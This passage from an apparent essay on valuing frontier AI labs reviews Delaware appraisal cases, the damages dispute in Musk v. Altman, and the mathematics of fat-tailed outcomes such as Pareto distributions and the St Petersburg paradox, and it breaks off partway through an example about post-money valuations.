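A simplified example shows how such differences multiply. Suppose a company will produce $90 million of cash next year, with 1 percent annual growth after that and a 10 percent discount rate. The terminal value formula gives a value of $1 billion. Raising the first year's cash by a quarter increases the value to $1.25 billion. Also raising growth to 3 percent brings it to $1.61 billion, and then lowering the discount rate to 8 percent brings it to $2.25 billion. An expert could defend each of the three changes, and together they multiply the value by 2.25, almost exactly the ratio between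 the two values for Dell.

Laster, who tried the case, built his own model in 2016 using two forecasts. One, from the Boston Consulting Group, assumed that Dell would achieve a quarter of its planned savings. The other was one the buyers had given to their lenders. After his adjustments, the forecasts produced values of $16.43 and $18.81 a share. He averaged them to get $17.62, 28 percent above the deal price.

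Laster gave the deal price no weight, for reasons still worth taking seriously. Buyout firms work backward from the return they want to earn, so the most they will bid may be less than the company is worth. He also thought that investors were too focused on Dell's weak short-term results. Rival bidders had reason to be wary, because anyone who outbid a founder with better knowledge of the business would probably be paying too much.

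The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision in December 2017. It pointed out that many analysts followed Dell and that the company's shares traded heavily, and it found no evidence that investors had misunderstood it. Dell's independent directors had looked for other buyers, and nobody had made a better offer that proved viable. The court did not set a value itself, but it told Laster he could simply adopt $13.75.

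### The move toward the deal price

Four months earlier, the same court had reversed another award, for DFC Global, a payday lender that a private equity firm bought for $9.50 a share. The shareholders' expert valued DFC at $17.90 a share and the company's expert at $7.94. The trial judge, Chancellor Andre Bouchard, gave equal weight to a discounted cash flow ($13.07), comparable companies ($8.07) and the deal price, and got $10.21. DFC pointed out a mistake in his cash flow model. Correcting it would have lowered the award, but Bouchard decided that the corrected model also needed faster long-run growth. He raised the rate from 3.1 to 4 percent, and the award rose to $10.30. The Supreme Court found no basis in the record for the faster growth and asked for a better explanation of why the deal price deserved only a third of the weight.

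The third case concerned Aruba Networks, which Hewlett-Packard bought in 2015 for $24.67 a share. Laster took the two reversals to mean that he should rely on markets. He couldn't confidently measure the synergies in the deal price, so he used Aruba's average share price before news of the deal, $17.13. In 2019 the Supreme Court reversed him again and set the value at $19.10, which it presented as a market value, the deal price minus synergies. Laster later pointed out that the $19.10 came from Hewlett-Packard's own internal discounted cash flow analysis.

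| Company | Company's expert | Shareholders' expert | Ratio | Deal price | Trial judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell | $12.68 | $28.61 | 2.3 | $13.75 | $17.62 |
| DFC Global | $7.94 | $17.90 | 2.3 | $9.50 | $10.30 |
| Aruba Networks | $19.75 | $32.57 | 1.6 | $24.67 | $17.13 |

All three trial judges set values below the midpoint between the experts' figures, and the judge in Aruba chose a figure below both experts'. Three famous cases are not a fair sample, since parties who nearly agree on a value tend to settle and leave no public record. But these were listed companies with audited accounts and a daily share price, which gave the experts more to agree on than they would have with a private lab.

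The argument for using the deal price is mainly about incentives. A buyer who pays too much loses its own money, and one who offers too little may lose the company to a rival. An expert witness faces neither risk. But appraisal exists to check the deal price, and a court can't do that if it always adopts that price. Dissenters can even end up with less than the shareholders who accepted the deal. In the Aruba case, they were awarded 23 percent less than the merger price, before interest.

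The Delaware Supreme Court has never made the deal price a formal presumption. According to Akin Gump's commentary *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies Significance of Deal Price in Appraisal Cases*, the court declined to do so in both 2017 decisions, which left some confusion about when another method may prevail.

The deal price is a poor guide when the buyer is the controlling shareholder. In *Emerging Communications* (2004), the controlling shareholder of a telephone company in the US Virgin Islands bought out the other holders at $10.25 a share. An investment bank had called the price fair, but the buyer had withheld the company's latest, higher forecasts from the bank and the independent directors. The court set the fair value at $38.05 a share, about 3.7 times the deal price.

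The experts' valuations are no closer in an internal reorganization, where there may be no outside buyer. Vice Chancellor Fioravanti valued a small broker-dealer group after it merged its two holding companies in an exchange of shares. The parties' valuations were far apart. He chose an adjusted version of the dissenting shareholder's model, which valued the business based on its earnings. OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization was closer to this kind of transaction than to the sale of Dell, because no rival bidder set the terms.

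### Young technology companies

Appraisals of young technology companies are more relevant to a frontier lab, but few of them end with a court setting a value. Zoox, a self-driving car company, was still at the prototype stage when Amazon agreed to buy it in 2020. Two shareholders asked for an appraisal of 2,000 shares. *Sims and Venuti Discuss 'Zoox' and the Intersection of Stock Appraisal* reports that these were worth less than $2,000 at the merger price, and that the court thought their fair value was probably no more than $20,000 even if everything the shareholders alleged was true. That is too little to justify paying a valuation expert for each side.

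The Zoox shareholders' real aim was to collect evidence for a different lawsuit, so in January 2022 the court limited the documents they could demand, according to Potter Anderson's *Wei, et al. v. Zoox, Inc*. The ruling did not set a value for Zoox or for the chance that self-driving cars would succeed.

The later lawsuit, *Wei v. Levinson*, alleges that Zoox's leaders breached their duties to ordinary shareholders. Amazon paid $1.3 billion, most of which went to holders of notes and preferred shares, who had to be paid before ordinary shareholders. Zoox's lawyer argued in 2024 that the company had been close to liquidation and that only Amazon's offer included anything for ordinary shareholders (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Deal Saved Zoox Robotaxi From Liquidation, Court Told*, 2024). In June 2025 the court refused to dismiss the claims against the managers on the board.

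Zoox's ordinary shareholders are paid last, which explains why the two groups could see the same offer so differently. If, for illustration, noteholders and preferred holders must receive $1.2 billion before anyone else, a sale at $1.3 billion leaves $100 million for ordinary shares. A one in ten chance of building a $20 billion company, with nothing otherwise, would be worth $1.88 billion to the ordinary holders on average, ignoring delay and new investors. But the investors paid first would be giving up a certain $1.2 billion for a one in ten chance of either collecting it or converting into ordinary shares, so they have less reason to wait.

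A court did reach a value for FairX, a start-up that ran a futures exchange for small investors. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company, agreed to buy it in January 2022 for $330 million. Most of the payment was in Coinbase stock, so its value had fallen to $310.4 million by the closing date. Two venture funds that owned about 15 percent of FairX demanded an appraisal, and their expert used a discounted cash flow to value the company at $573 million. On the other side, the shareholders who had sold argued for no more than about $150 million, but their expert said only that the company was worth less than $310.4 million.

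According to the court record, investors had also bought shares in April 2021 at a price that valued FairX at $105 million before their money went in. The same month, FairX got a $40 million valuation to set the price of employee stock options. Laster gave that valuation no weight, since a low figure makes the options more valuable to staff. He called the values from funding rounds helpful but weak evidence, because investors bargain over their other rights at the same time as the price.

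The sale was badly run. FairX's chief executive, Neal Brady, approached Coinbase without asking his board. When Coinbase asked what price he wanted, he answered "less than 550", in millions, with a winking emoji, which set a ceiling before bidding began. He called off a meeting with another interested company, and he negotiated better terms for himself while making only a soft request for a higher price. Coinbase had secretly asked a venture firm to delay its answer about investing in FairX, which made it harder for FairX to stay independent.

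The managers then tried to change the evidence. After a lawyer told them that Delaware judges often use a company's own forecasts, the managers lowered FairX's. One version cut forecast five-year operating profit by about 85 percent, and the next day's version by about 98 percent. Laster found the dissenters' account more credible on the whole. But he rejected the higher forecasts the dissenters' expert had used, even though FairX's managers had prepared them in good faith to raise money.

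Laster objected that FairX had no record of earnings and was attempting something new. The forecasts described what would happen if the plan worked, and he expected the company either to "succeed brilliantly" or to be worth nothing. A former director who favored the higher valuation admitted at trial that the chance of meeting the forecasts was "50/50". Sophisticated investors had also seen the optimistic case and voted for the sale anyway. Laster adopted the $330 million deal price, which he called the "least bad" option. Neither side had asked him to use that price (Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, 2024, *Chancery Finds Deal Price is the “Least Bad” Methodology*).

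An economist might have weighted the two outcomes by their odds. If success meant a company worth $1 billion and failure meant zero, a price of $330 million implied about a one-in-three chance of success, ignoring delay. At even odds, the company would have been worth $500 million. But a court would have needed evidence for both the odds and the value of success, and FairX had too little history to provide it. Halving the expert's $573 million could have counted the risk of failure twice, because a high discount rate may already allow for it.

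Laster relied on the buyer to judge the odds. That would be reasonable after a competitive sale, but he believed that Brady had "left value on the table" and described the price as a probable floor. The award could therefore be too low, even by the judge's own account. It could also be too high, because Coinbase may have paid for synergies that nobody measured. The sellers had the burden of proving those synergies and offered no figure, so he deducted nothing.

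Delaware law allows a judge to count future gains that a party can prove, but not speculative ones. For a frontier lab, this rule would matter more than any choice of discount rate. A shareholder who claimed that a 2 percent chance of transformative AI accounted for most of a lab's value would have to support the 2 percent with evidence. If the judge found that evidence too speculative, the judge would in effect treat the chance as zero, unless the deal price already included it.

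### Musk's damages claim against OpenAI

*Musk v. Altman*, a federal case in California, is the closest any court has come to valuing claims on a frontier lab at trial. Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, accusing Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, with Microsoft's help. He wanted the defendants to give up their gains, which an economist hired by his lawyers, C. Paul Wazzan, estimated at $78.8 billion to $135 billion, according to the TechCrunch report *Elon Musk said Sam Altman ‘stole’ a non-profit*. Other reports put the top at $134 billion.

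Wazzan started with the value of OpenAI's business, for which he used the $500 billion valuation from the fall of 2025, according to The Information. He then worked out how much of the business belonged to the charity, and attributed 50 to 75 percent of the charity's value to Musk.

In at least part of his calculation, Wazzan used 26.2 percent, which matches the OpenAI Foundation's stake after the recapitalization. If he also used that figure for the charity's share, the charity's holding was worth $131 billion. Half of that is $65.5 billion, and three quarters is about $98 billion. The Information reports a maximum of $109 billion from OpenAI, so his high case must have put the charity's holding at around $145 billion. The rest of his total came from Microsoft.

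The first two steps relied on an investor price and an ownership percentage, so the attribution to Musk was the most contestable part. Wazzan based it on four considerations:

- Musk's share of the donations, with extra importance for the early ones
- his other contributions, such as recruiting scientists
- a 2017 table of proposed ownership stakes in a for-profit company that the founders discussed but never created
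- the large stake that Musk holds in xAI

OpenAI and Microsoft asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude this part of his testimony. Federal rules require a judge to keep out expert opinions that don't rest on a reliable method. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6*, filed in February 2026, mainly argues that nobody could reproduce the 50 to 75 percent. Wazzan had not said how much weight he gave each consideration. When asked how much of the range came from Musk's money and how much from Musk's other help, he said he hadn't "parsed it out."

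Wazzan also hadn't estimated anyone's contribution except Musk's. He credited Musk with recruiting the scientists Ilya Sutskever and Durk Kingma, but couldn't say whether Sutskever's work or Musk's recruitment of him was worth more, and didn't know who Kingma was. The 2017 table assumed that Musk would invest $100 million in the proposed company, but he never did. Wazzan used Musk's stake in xAI but left out Musk's smaller stakes in other companies.

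The filing is one side's argument, but these objections are strong because many of them rest on Wazzan's own sworn answers. Musk's lawyers replied that the four considerations supported one another, that an AI company was a better comparison than a carmaker like Tesla, and that the defendants' experts had offered no numerical method of their own for valuing non-financial help. The last point is fair in that there may be no good way to say what fraction of OpenAI's value one founder created, but that is hardly a reason to trust a fraction as high as three quarters.

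At a hearing in March 2026, Gonzalez Rogers said a jury would understand that Wazzan was "pulling these numbers out of the air." When Musk's lawyer mentioned the 50 to 75 percent, she added, "or 2%." Two percent of a $131 billion holding is $2.6 billion, a twenty-fifth of what 50 percent gives. She still let him testify, on the grounds that, as The Information puts it, his calculations essentially used start-up math.

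Treating Musk as a start-up investor might have supported a much smaller number. If he had invested his $38 million under the 100-times cap that applied to OpenAI's earliest investors, his return could not have exceeded $3.8 billion, about a twentieth of Wazzan's minimum. That comparison is also imperfect, since Musk gave his money earlier, when the risk was greater. But a donor gets no equity, so a calculation that treats the donation as a founder's stake needs a justification.

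The choice of valuation date would also have caused disputes. *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation*, in the National Law Review (2026), describes how quickly the values of AI companies were changing. OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion at the end of March 2026, a month before the trial. At the later valuation, ignoring dilution from new investors, half of a 26.2 percent stake is worth about $112 billion, more than Wazzan's maximum for OpenAI. An appraisal avoids this dispute because the valuation date is the merger's closing date.

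By the time of the trial, Musk wanted the money to go to the charity and not to him. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the defendants could have had to pay the OpenAI Foundation up to $150 billion. Musk also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company, neither of which would have required a valuation. Once the charity was to be the recipient, it would have been more useful to measure how much value had left the charity, whoever had donated it, than to measure Musk's share of the credit. If Wazzan did use the Foundation's new stake as his starting point, his calculation would have left out any value the charity lost in the recapitalization, because it took the result of that exchange as given.

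The court never decided between these approaches. During a hearing on remedies, Gonzalez Rogers told Wazzan that his analysis seemed "devoid of connection to the underlying facts." The jury's verdict interrupted that hearing on May 18. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it immediately and dismissed Musk's claims.

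The deadline for each claim depended on when the alleged harm took place, and the cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022. The jury answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026), so it did not decide whether anyone had breached a charitable trust. The damages phase will not continue, Local News Matters reported. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. For the case to produce a valuation, he would have to overturn the ruling on timing, prove that the defendants did something wrong, and then persuade a court to accept a method for measuring their gains.

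### Who can bring the public's claim?

Members of the public can't ask for an appraisal of OpenAI, because the right belongs to shareholders. Appraisal would have been of little use to the charity either. Before the recapitalization, the charity had a claim on a limited liability company, and Delaware gives owners of such companies appraisal rights only if a contract provides for them. Appraisal also protects holders who refuse a deal, and the charity's board agreed to the recapitalization.

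Musk tried, as a donor, to enforce the charity's purpose. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied that he had given his money without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. Except in special cases like the one he alleged, enforcement is up to the two attorneys general, who reviewed the recapitalization before it went ahead. An attorney general can sue if the price looks too low, and a trial would then produce competing valuations, much as an appraisal does. A negotiated settlement need not produce a public valuation or let an outside expert challenge the one the parties relied on.

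## How can a firm be valued when rare outcomes hold most of the value?

FairX had two likely outcomes, brilliant success and nothing. A frontier lab needs at least three, because ordinary success and transformative AI would be worth such different amounts. Imagine a lab that has a 50 percent chance of being worth nothing, a small chance, p, of being worth $30 trillion, and otherwise ends up worth $1 trillion. All three figures are present values, so they already allow for delay. The lab's average, or mean, value in trillions of dollars is:

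(0.5 − p) × 1 + p × 30 = 0.5 + 29p

| Chance of the $30 trillion outcome (p) | Mean value | Part of the mean that comes from that outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.645 trillion | 23% |
| 2% | $1.08 trillion | 56% |
| 5% | $1.95 trillion | 77% |

Each extra percentage point of p adds $290 billion to the lab's value, or $75 billion to the value of a 26 percent stake. Few people could say with any confidence whether p is 2 percent or 3 percent.

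### What evidence could separate 0.5 percent from 5 percent?

Track records help very little in estimating a lab's chance of reaching the top outcome. If one person puts that chance at 0.5 percent and another puts it at 5 percent, they expect the lab to fall short with 99.5 and 95 percent confidence, so a single failure barely favors the lower estimate. After 100 independent failures, the evidence would favor it by about 100 to 1. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, and their results are linked because they depend on the same kind of technical progress.

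A valuer can make more progress by breaking p into three probabilities: that transformative AI arrives soon enough, that this lab is among the leaders, and that the labs keep a good part of the gains. If these are 40, 25 and 20 percent, each given the ones before it, p is 2 percent. A more hopeful valuer might say 50, 40 and 25 percent, which gives 5 percent, and a less hopeful one might say 20, 25 and 10 percent, which gives 0.5 percent. None of these numbers seems extreme, yet the more hopeful valuer's valuation is three times the less hopeful one's.

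People disagree most openly about the arrival of transformative AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) note in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that many chief executives of AI companies expect a century's worth of progress within a few years. The researchers also call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast society changes. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

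Their argument affects the size of the payoff as well as its probability. Suppose the example lab earns the same money in its top outcome, but ten years later than expected. At a discount rate of 15 percent, the $30 trillion shrinks to $7.4 trillion, and with p at 2 percent the lab's mean value falls from $1.08 trillion to $0.63 trillion. So a valuer can be sure that transformative AI is coming and still think $30 trillion is far too high for the top outcome.

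Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. A valuer doesn't need one, because the lab's mean value rises in a straight line with p. An investor who gives 80 percent credence to people who put p at 0.5 percent, and 20 percent to people who put it at 5 percent, can use the weighted average of 1.4 percent, which makes the lab worth $906 billion.

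New evidence can change the value a lot. Suppose AI agents began writing research papers that expert reviewers accepted, and a valuer thought this was four times as likely if the lab was heading for its top outcome as if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, p would rise from 2 percent to about 7.5 percent, and the lab's mean value would rise from $1.08 trillion to $2.7 trillion. A valuer who thought the papers were no evidence of where the lab was heading would leave the value unchanged.

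### The mathematics of fat tails

Real firms have more than three possible values. A common way to describe a fat tail, in which rare extremes hold much of the average value, is the Pareto distribution. It has a minimum value, m, and the chance that the outcome exceeds some larger value x is:

chance of exceeding x = (m ÷ x)^α

The exponent α sets how quickly large outcomes become rare. If α is 1, doubling the threshold halves the chance of exceeding it, so an outcome above $2 trillion is half as likely as one above $1 trillion. If α is 2, doubling the threshold cuts the chance to a quarter.

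Every outcome is at least the minimum, m, so the mean is m plus the sum of the chances of exceeding each higher value. For α above 1, that sum is m ÷ (α − 1), so the mean is αm ÷ (α − 1).

| α | Mean | Part of the mean from the best 1 percent of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2m | 10% |
| 1.3 | 4.3m | 35% |
| 1.1 | 11m | 66% |
| 1.05 | 21m | 80% |
| 1 or less | infinite | – |

With α at 1.1, half of all outcomes are below 1.9m, although the mean is 11m. Someone who watched a few such firms would probably conclude that they were worth about twice the minimum. An infinite mean implies that the average of a growing sample never settles, because sooner or later a firm turns up that is large enough to change it. It doesn't imply that any firm is worth an infinite amount.

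Reducing α from 1.1 to 1.05 nearly doubles the mean, but telling the two values apart takes a lot of data. The typical error in an estimate of α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of firms, so a statistician would need results from about 1,900 firms to reduce the error to half the 0.05 gap.

### The St Petersburg game and growth stocks

In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli described a game in which an infinite mean leads to an absurd price. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if the first head comes on the first toss, two if it comes on the second, four if it comes on the third, and so on. Paul has a 1/2 chance of winning one ducat, a 1/4 chance of two, and a 1/8 chance of four, so each possible outcome adds half a ducat to his average winnings. The average is infinite because there are infinitely many possible outcomes, yet hardly anyone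 would pay more than a few ducats to play. The winnings follow a Pareto distribution with α equal to 1, as the newsletter essay *On Power Laws* points out.

David Durand argued in 1957 that growth stocks raise the same problem. In his article, which Chew (2022) reprints at length in *St Petersburg Paradox*, Peter sets up a company and offers Paul shares whose dividends grow every year. Eisdorfer and Giaccotto (2014), in *The St. Petersburg Paradox and Capital Asset Pricing*, go through the mathematics. Let r be the discount rate and g the growth rate of the dividend, and suppose the coin lands heads with probability r ÷ (1 + r), which is 13 percent if r is 15 percent. Paul gets a dividend D if the first toss is tails, D × (1 + g) if the second is too, and so on until the first head. His chance of still being in the game after t tosses is 1 ÷ (1 + r)^t, exactly the factor by which a discounted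 cash flow reduces a payment t years away. So the game and the share have the same value:

value = D ÷ (r − g) if g is less than r, and infinite otherwise

This is the terminal value formula again, so assuming fast enough growth forever leads to the same absurd price as the coin game.

Most explanations of why Paul won't pay much also apply to investors. One is that Peter can't pay the larger prizes. Durand calculated that if the first prize is $1, Peter would owe more than the value of the gold in Fort Knox after 35 tails, and about as much as the US national debt of the 1950s after 38. If that debt is the most he can pay, the game is worth only about $20. Shapley (1972), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, thought Peter's limited funds were reason enough for Paul to refuse to pay much, because no rational person would believe in the larger prizes.

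In other explanations, the prizes are as stated, but Paul should still pay less than their mean value. Bernoulli argued that an extra ducat matters less to someone who is already rich. A century later, W. A. Whitworth reasoned that a prudent gambler stakes only a fixed proportion of his wealth on any one bet, to avoid ruin. By Whitworth's reasoning, a pension fund with a thousand investments could pay close to the mean value for a small piece of the example lab, but a charity with nearly all its wealth in the lab would have good reason to sell some of its stake for less than the mean value.

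Durand concluded that the growth-stock problem offered "no great hope of a satisfactory solution", which the investor Benjamin Graham (1957) quoted two months later. Székely and Richards returned to Durand's article in *The St. Petersburg paradox and the crash of high-tech stocks in 2000*. Durand did suggest that, because a company can invest only a limited amount of capital at unusually high returns, the valuer's main task is to estimate how long those returns will last. J. B. Williams had already proposed a curve in which dividends grow quickly for a time and then level off, which always gives a finite value.

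Eisdorfer and Giaccotto developed this idea by letting growth vary at random around a long-run rate. In their model, a share has a finite value if the long-run rate is low enough, however fast the company is growing now. That mostly solves the problem for ordinary technology companies, because competition eventually slows their growth to that of the whole economy. It helps less with a frontier lab, because transformative AI could make the whole economy grow faster. Interest rates would probably rise too. Since the formula depends on the gap between the discount rate r and the growth rate g, a valuer who correctly predicted a boom still might not know what the lab was worth.

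### Uncertain growth raises the value

Suppose a company will pay $1 a share next year and the discount rate is 15 percent. If growth will certainly be 4 percent, the share is worth $9.09. If growth is equally likely to be 0 or 8 percent, the share is worth either $6.67 or $14.29, an average of $10.48. If growth is equally likely to be −4 or 12 percent, the average is $19.30. Expected growth is 4 percent in all three cases, but higher growth adds more to the value than equally lower growth takes away.

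Pastor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, used this effect to defend the share prices of the dot-com boom against critics who argued that they required impossible growth. If a share costs 50 times its dividend and the discount rate is 20 percent, the growth formula requires 18 percent growth forever. But if growth is uncertain, with every rate in a range equally likely and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, expected growth of only 13.06 percent gives the same price.

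This result depends heavily on the top of the growth range, which reaches 19.99 percent, just below the discount rate. About 62 percent of the share's value comes from a 7 percent chance that growth will exceed 19 percent. The formula also works only if growth is certain to stay below the discount rate. If an investor allowed even a tiny chance of permanent growth at 20 percent, the share's calculated value would be infinite.

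For their main test, Pastor and Veronesi used a more realistic model in which competition could arrive in any year and end a company's unusually high profits. They expected this to take 20 years for the Nasdaq stock index as a whole. On March 10, 2000, when the index peaked, its companies were worth 8.55 times the book value of their equity. With plausible assumptions about profits and risk but no uncertainty about average profitability, the model gave a ratio of only 4.87. The model matched the actual ratio when that uncertainty had a standard deviation of 3.38 percentage points a year.

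A valuer who can choose any level of uncertainty can justify almost any price, so Pastor and Veronesi looked for an independent check. In their model, more uncertainty also makes share prices more volatile. The uncertainty they needed to justify prices implied volatility of about 47 percent a year, and actual volatility was between 41 and 47 percent. This match supports their account but doesn't prove it, because irrational trading can also make prices volatile. The model fit some companies poorly. To justify the price of Priceline, an online travel company, they needed volatility of 192 percent, even when they assumed optimistic profits.

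A later survey, *Learning in Financial Markets* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2009), reports that the median US company falls from 2.25 times book value at one year old to 1.25 times at ten years old. That fits the theory, because investors learn more about a company as it ages. But the survey also describes how success can lower the value of a new technology's shares. While the technology is small, investors can spread its risk by owning other things. Once the whole economy depends on it, they can't, so they demand a higher return and the shares lose value. The sensitivity of Nasdaq shares to the wider market doubled between 1997 and 2002. Anyone valuing a frontier lab should therefore probably use a higher discount rate for the outcome in which AI transforms the economy.

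### Scenarios and simulations

In late 1999, two teams valued Amazon, which had never made a profit, and tried to account for its very uncertain future. *Valuing dot-coms* (Desmet, Francis and colleagues, 2000), an article from the consulting firm McKinsey, recommended starting with what a company might look like in ten or more years and working back to the present. It described four futures for Amazon and gave each a probability.

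| Scenario | Sales in 2010 | Profit margin | Value in 1999 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $85 billion | 14% | $79 billion | 5% |
| B | $60 billion | 11% | $37 billion | 35% |
| C | $41 billion | 8% | $15 billion | 35% |
| D | $17 billion | 7% | $3 billion | 25% |

The average was $23 billion, which happened to be Amazon's market value at the end of October 1999. Other plausible probabilities gave values from $16 billion to $32 billion. Because the probabilities already covered the risk of poor results, Desmet and colleagues didn't also raise the discount rate for it.

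The method makes a valuer's assumptions easy to see and criticize, but it leaves out any future the valuer doesn't think of. All four scenarios treated Amazon as a retailer, and none included cloud computing, which later earned much of the company's profit.

Schwartz and Moon (2000), in *Rational Pricing of Internet Companies*, valued Amazon by simulating its future 100,000 times. In each run, sales grew randomly, at a rate that started very high and tended to fall toward 6 percent a year. Amazon went bankrupt if its cash ran out. Otherwise, they valued it after 25 years at ten times its pretax operating profit. The average value was about $5.5 billion, and Amazon went bankrupt in 27.9 percent of the runs.

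Two careful valuations of the same company, based on information from the same few months, differed by a factor of four. Profit margins explain part of the gap. Schwartz and Moon assumed that costs would take 94 percent of each extra dollar of sales, leaving a margin of 6 percent before fixed costs. If costs took 95 percent, that margin would shrink by a sixth.

A simulation can miss a rare outcome by chance. With p at 0.5 percent, an analyst who simulated the example lab only 100 times would have a 61 percent chance of never seeing the $30 trillion result. More runs easily fix that. A model's assumptions can also rule the outcome out, which is harder to notice. In Schwartz and Moon's model, half of any unusual growth tended to disappear within about ten quarters. With the same assumption, a simulated lab would have almost no chance of transforming the economy, however many times the analyst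 ran the simulation.

### Which methods drop the top outcome?

Instead of using probabilities, many valuers make a single "most likely" forecast or follow a common venture capital practice of discounting a successful outcome at a very high rate to allow for failure. The table applies several methods to the example lab. The venture calculation assumes a normal discount rate of 15 percent, a venture rate of 40 percent, and ordinary success in five years.

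| Method | p = 0.5% | p = 2% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three outcomes, weighted by probability | $0.645 trillion | $1.08 trillion | $1.95 trillion |
| Single forecast of ordinary success | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Failure and ordinary success, equally likely | $0.5 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| Ordinary success at a venture discount rate | $0.37 trillion | $0.37 trillion | $0.37 trillion |
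| Three outcomes, but with a best case of $3 trillion | $0.51 trillion | $0.54 trillion | $0.60 trillion |

Only the first method counts the top outcome in full. The single forecast leaves out both the top outcome and the risk of failure, and these two errors partly cancel. The forecast overvalues the lab by 55 percent if p is 0.5 percent and undervalues it by about half if p is 5 percent. A court that excluded transformative AI as too speculative, but accepted evidence that the lab might fail, would value the lab at $0.5 trillion, which is less than half its mean value if p is 2 percent.

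The last method may be the most misleading, because it looks thorough. A banker could present an optimistic case worth three times ordinary success, give it a reasonable probability, and still leave out nearly all the value above $1 trillion.

A venture discount rate shrinks distant payoffs the most. If the top outcome is 15 years away, discounting it at 40 percent instead of 15 percent reduces its present value from $30 trillion to $1.6 trillion. A valuer who also multiplies by the outcome's probability, p, counts the risk of failure twice.

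### What venture returns show

In records of start-up investments, a few successes produce most of the gains. Desmet and colleagues cite Morgan Stanley research on 1,243 technology companies that had gone public, 5 percent of which created more than 86 percent of the value. Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, studied more than 100,000 people at US venture firms and found that 5 percent of venture capitalists generated 90 percent of investment profits. Fewer than 40 percent of those who had made any investments were ever credited with a successful one.

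AngelList, a platform for investing in start-ups, estimated an exponent of about 2.3 for early-stage investments. In its convention the exponent is α + 1, so α is about 1.3 and the mean is 4.3m. The Morgan Stanley figure suggests a fatter tail, since a Pareto distribution in which 5 percent of firms hold 86 percent of the value has an α of about 1.05 and a mean of 21m. That comparison is rough because some of the companies lost value, which makes the winners' share of the total look larger.

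Even a precise α for start-ups would be a poor guide to a frontier lab. A start-up worth $10 million can grow a thousandfold and still be a medium-sized company, but a lab worth $1 trillion would have to reach $1 quadrillion, far more than any company has ever been worth. Samples of start-ups also contain no case of transformative AI, so we can't use them to estimate how likely it is.

### What limits the tail?

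The size of the world economy limits how much a firm can be worth, much as Peter's wealth limits the payout in the coin game. The world now produces somewhat more than $110 trillion a year. At a 15 percent discount rate, a lab that earned nothing for ten years would then need profits of about $18 trillion a year forever, about a sixth of current world output, to be worth $30 trillion today. At 8 percent, it would need about $5 trillion a year. Such profits are not impossible in an economy that AI has made much larger. To be worth $1 quadrillion at 15 percent, the lab would need more than $600 trillion a year.

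A limit also makes the exact shape of the tail matter much less. The next table gives the mean of a Pareto distribution when every outcome above a limit counts as the limit.

| α | No limit | Limit of 1,000m | Limit of 100m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11m | 6.0m | 4.7m |
| 1.05 | 21m | 6.8m | 5.1m |
| 1 | infinite | 7.9m | 5.6m |

If there is no limit, small changes in α raise the mean from 11m to infinity. A limit of 1,000m keeps the highest mean only about a third above the lowest, and lowering the limit to 100m reduces each mean by less than a third. A valuer who can defend even a very rough limit therefore avoids Durand's paradox, but still faces the problem of choosing p.

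Competition may keep profits far below what the world economy would allow. In Desmet and colleagues' worst scenario for Amazon, online shopping succeeded, but competition passed most of the benefit to customers, and the company was worth $3 billion instead of $79 billion. The same could happen to AI labs if several offered similar models. If competition left the example lab with a tenth of its top payoff, or $3 trillion, its mean value with p at 2 percent would be $0.54 trillion, half the original figure.

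Governments might also take part of the gains, as Sanders's proposed tax, paid in stock, would. If a government waited until a lab had transformed the economy and then took half, the top outcome would fall to $15 trillion and the mean value to $0.78 trillion. Money that goes to customers or taxpayers may well benefit the public, but a charity that owns shares in the lab doesn't receive it.

These limits are good reasons to reduce the $30 trillion estimate, unless it already allows for them, but weaker reasons to leave out the top outcome. Even if competition, taxes and delay together cut the value of that outcome by more than 90 percent, to $2.7 trillion, it would still supply a tenth of the lab's mean value with p at 2 percent.

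## Do funding rounds and share listings settle the price?

A valuer who can't decide whether p is 2 percent or 3 percent could infer it from what investors pay. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, buyers paid a price that valued the whole company at about $1.5 trillion. For the example lab in the previous section, whose mean value is 0.5 + 29p trillion dollars, that valuation would imply a p of about 3.4 percent.

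There are good reasons to accept the price that investors set. Unlike a bank that writes a fairness opinion, investors lose money if they pay too much. In private rounds, they can often see forecasts and question managers. Anyone who thinks other investors are ignoring transformative AI can buy shares to profit from their mistake, and that buying raises the price. Investors also don't have to prove their beliefs to a judge, so a market price can reflect possibilities that a court would reject as speculative.

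### Why post-money valuations run high

The press usually reports a private company's value as its post-money valuation, which is the price per share in the latest funding round multiplied by the total number of shares. A company's shares are rarely all alike, but this calculation treats them as if they were. New investors mostly buy preferred shares, which carry a liquidation preference, the right to be repaid first.

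Suppose an investor pays $20 million for 2 million preferred shares, or $10 each, and founders and staff own 8 million ordinary shares. The post-money valuation is $100 million. In a sale, the investor can either take back $20 million or convert to ordinary shares and take 20 percent of the proceeds. Three outcomes are equally likely.

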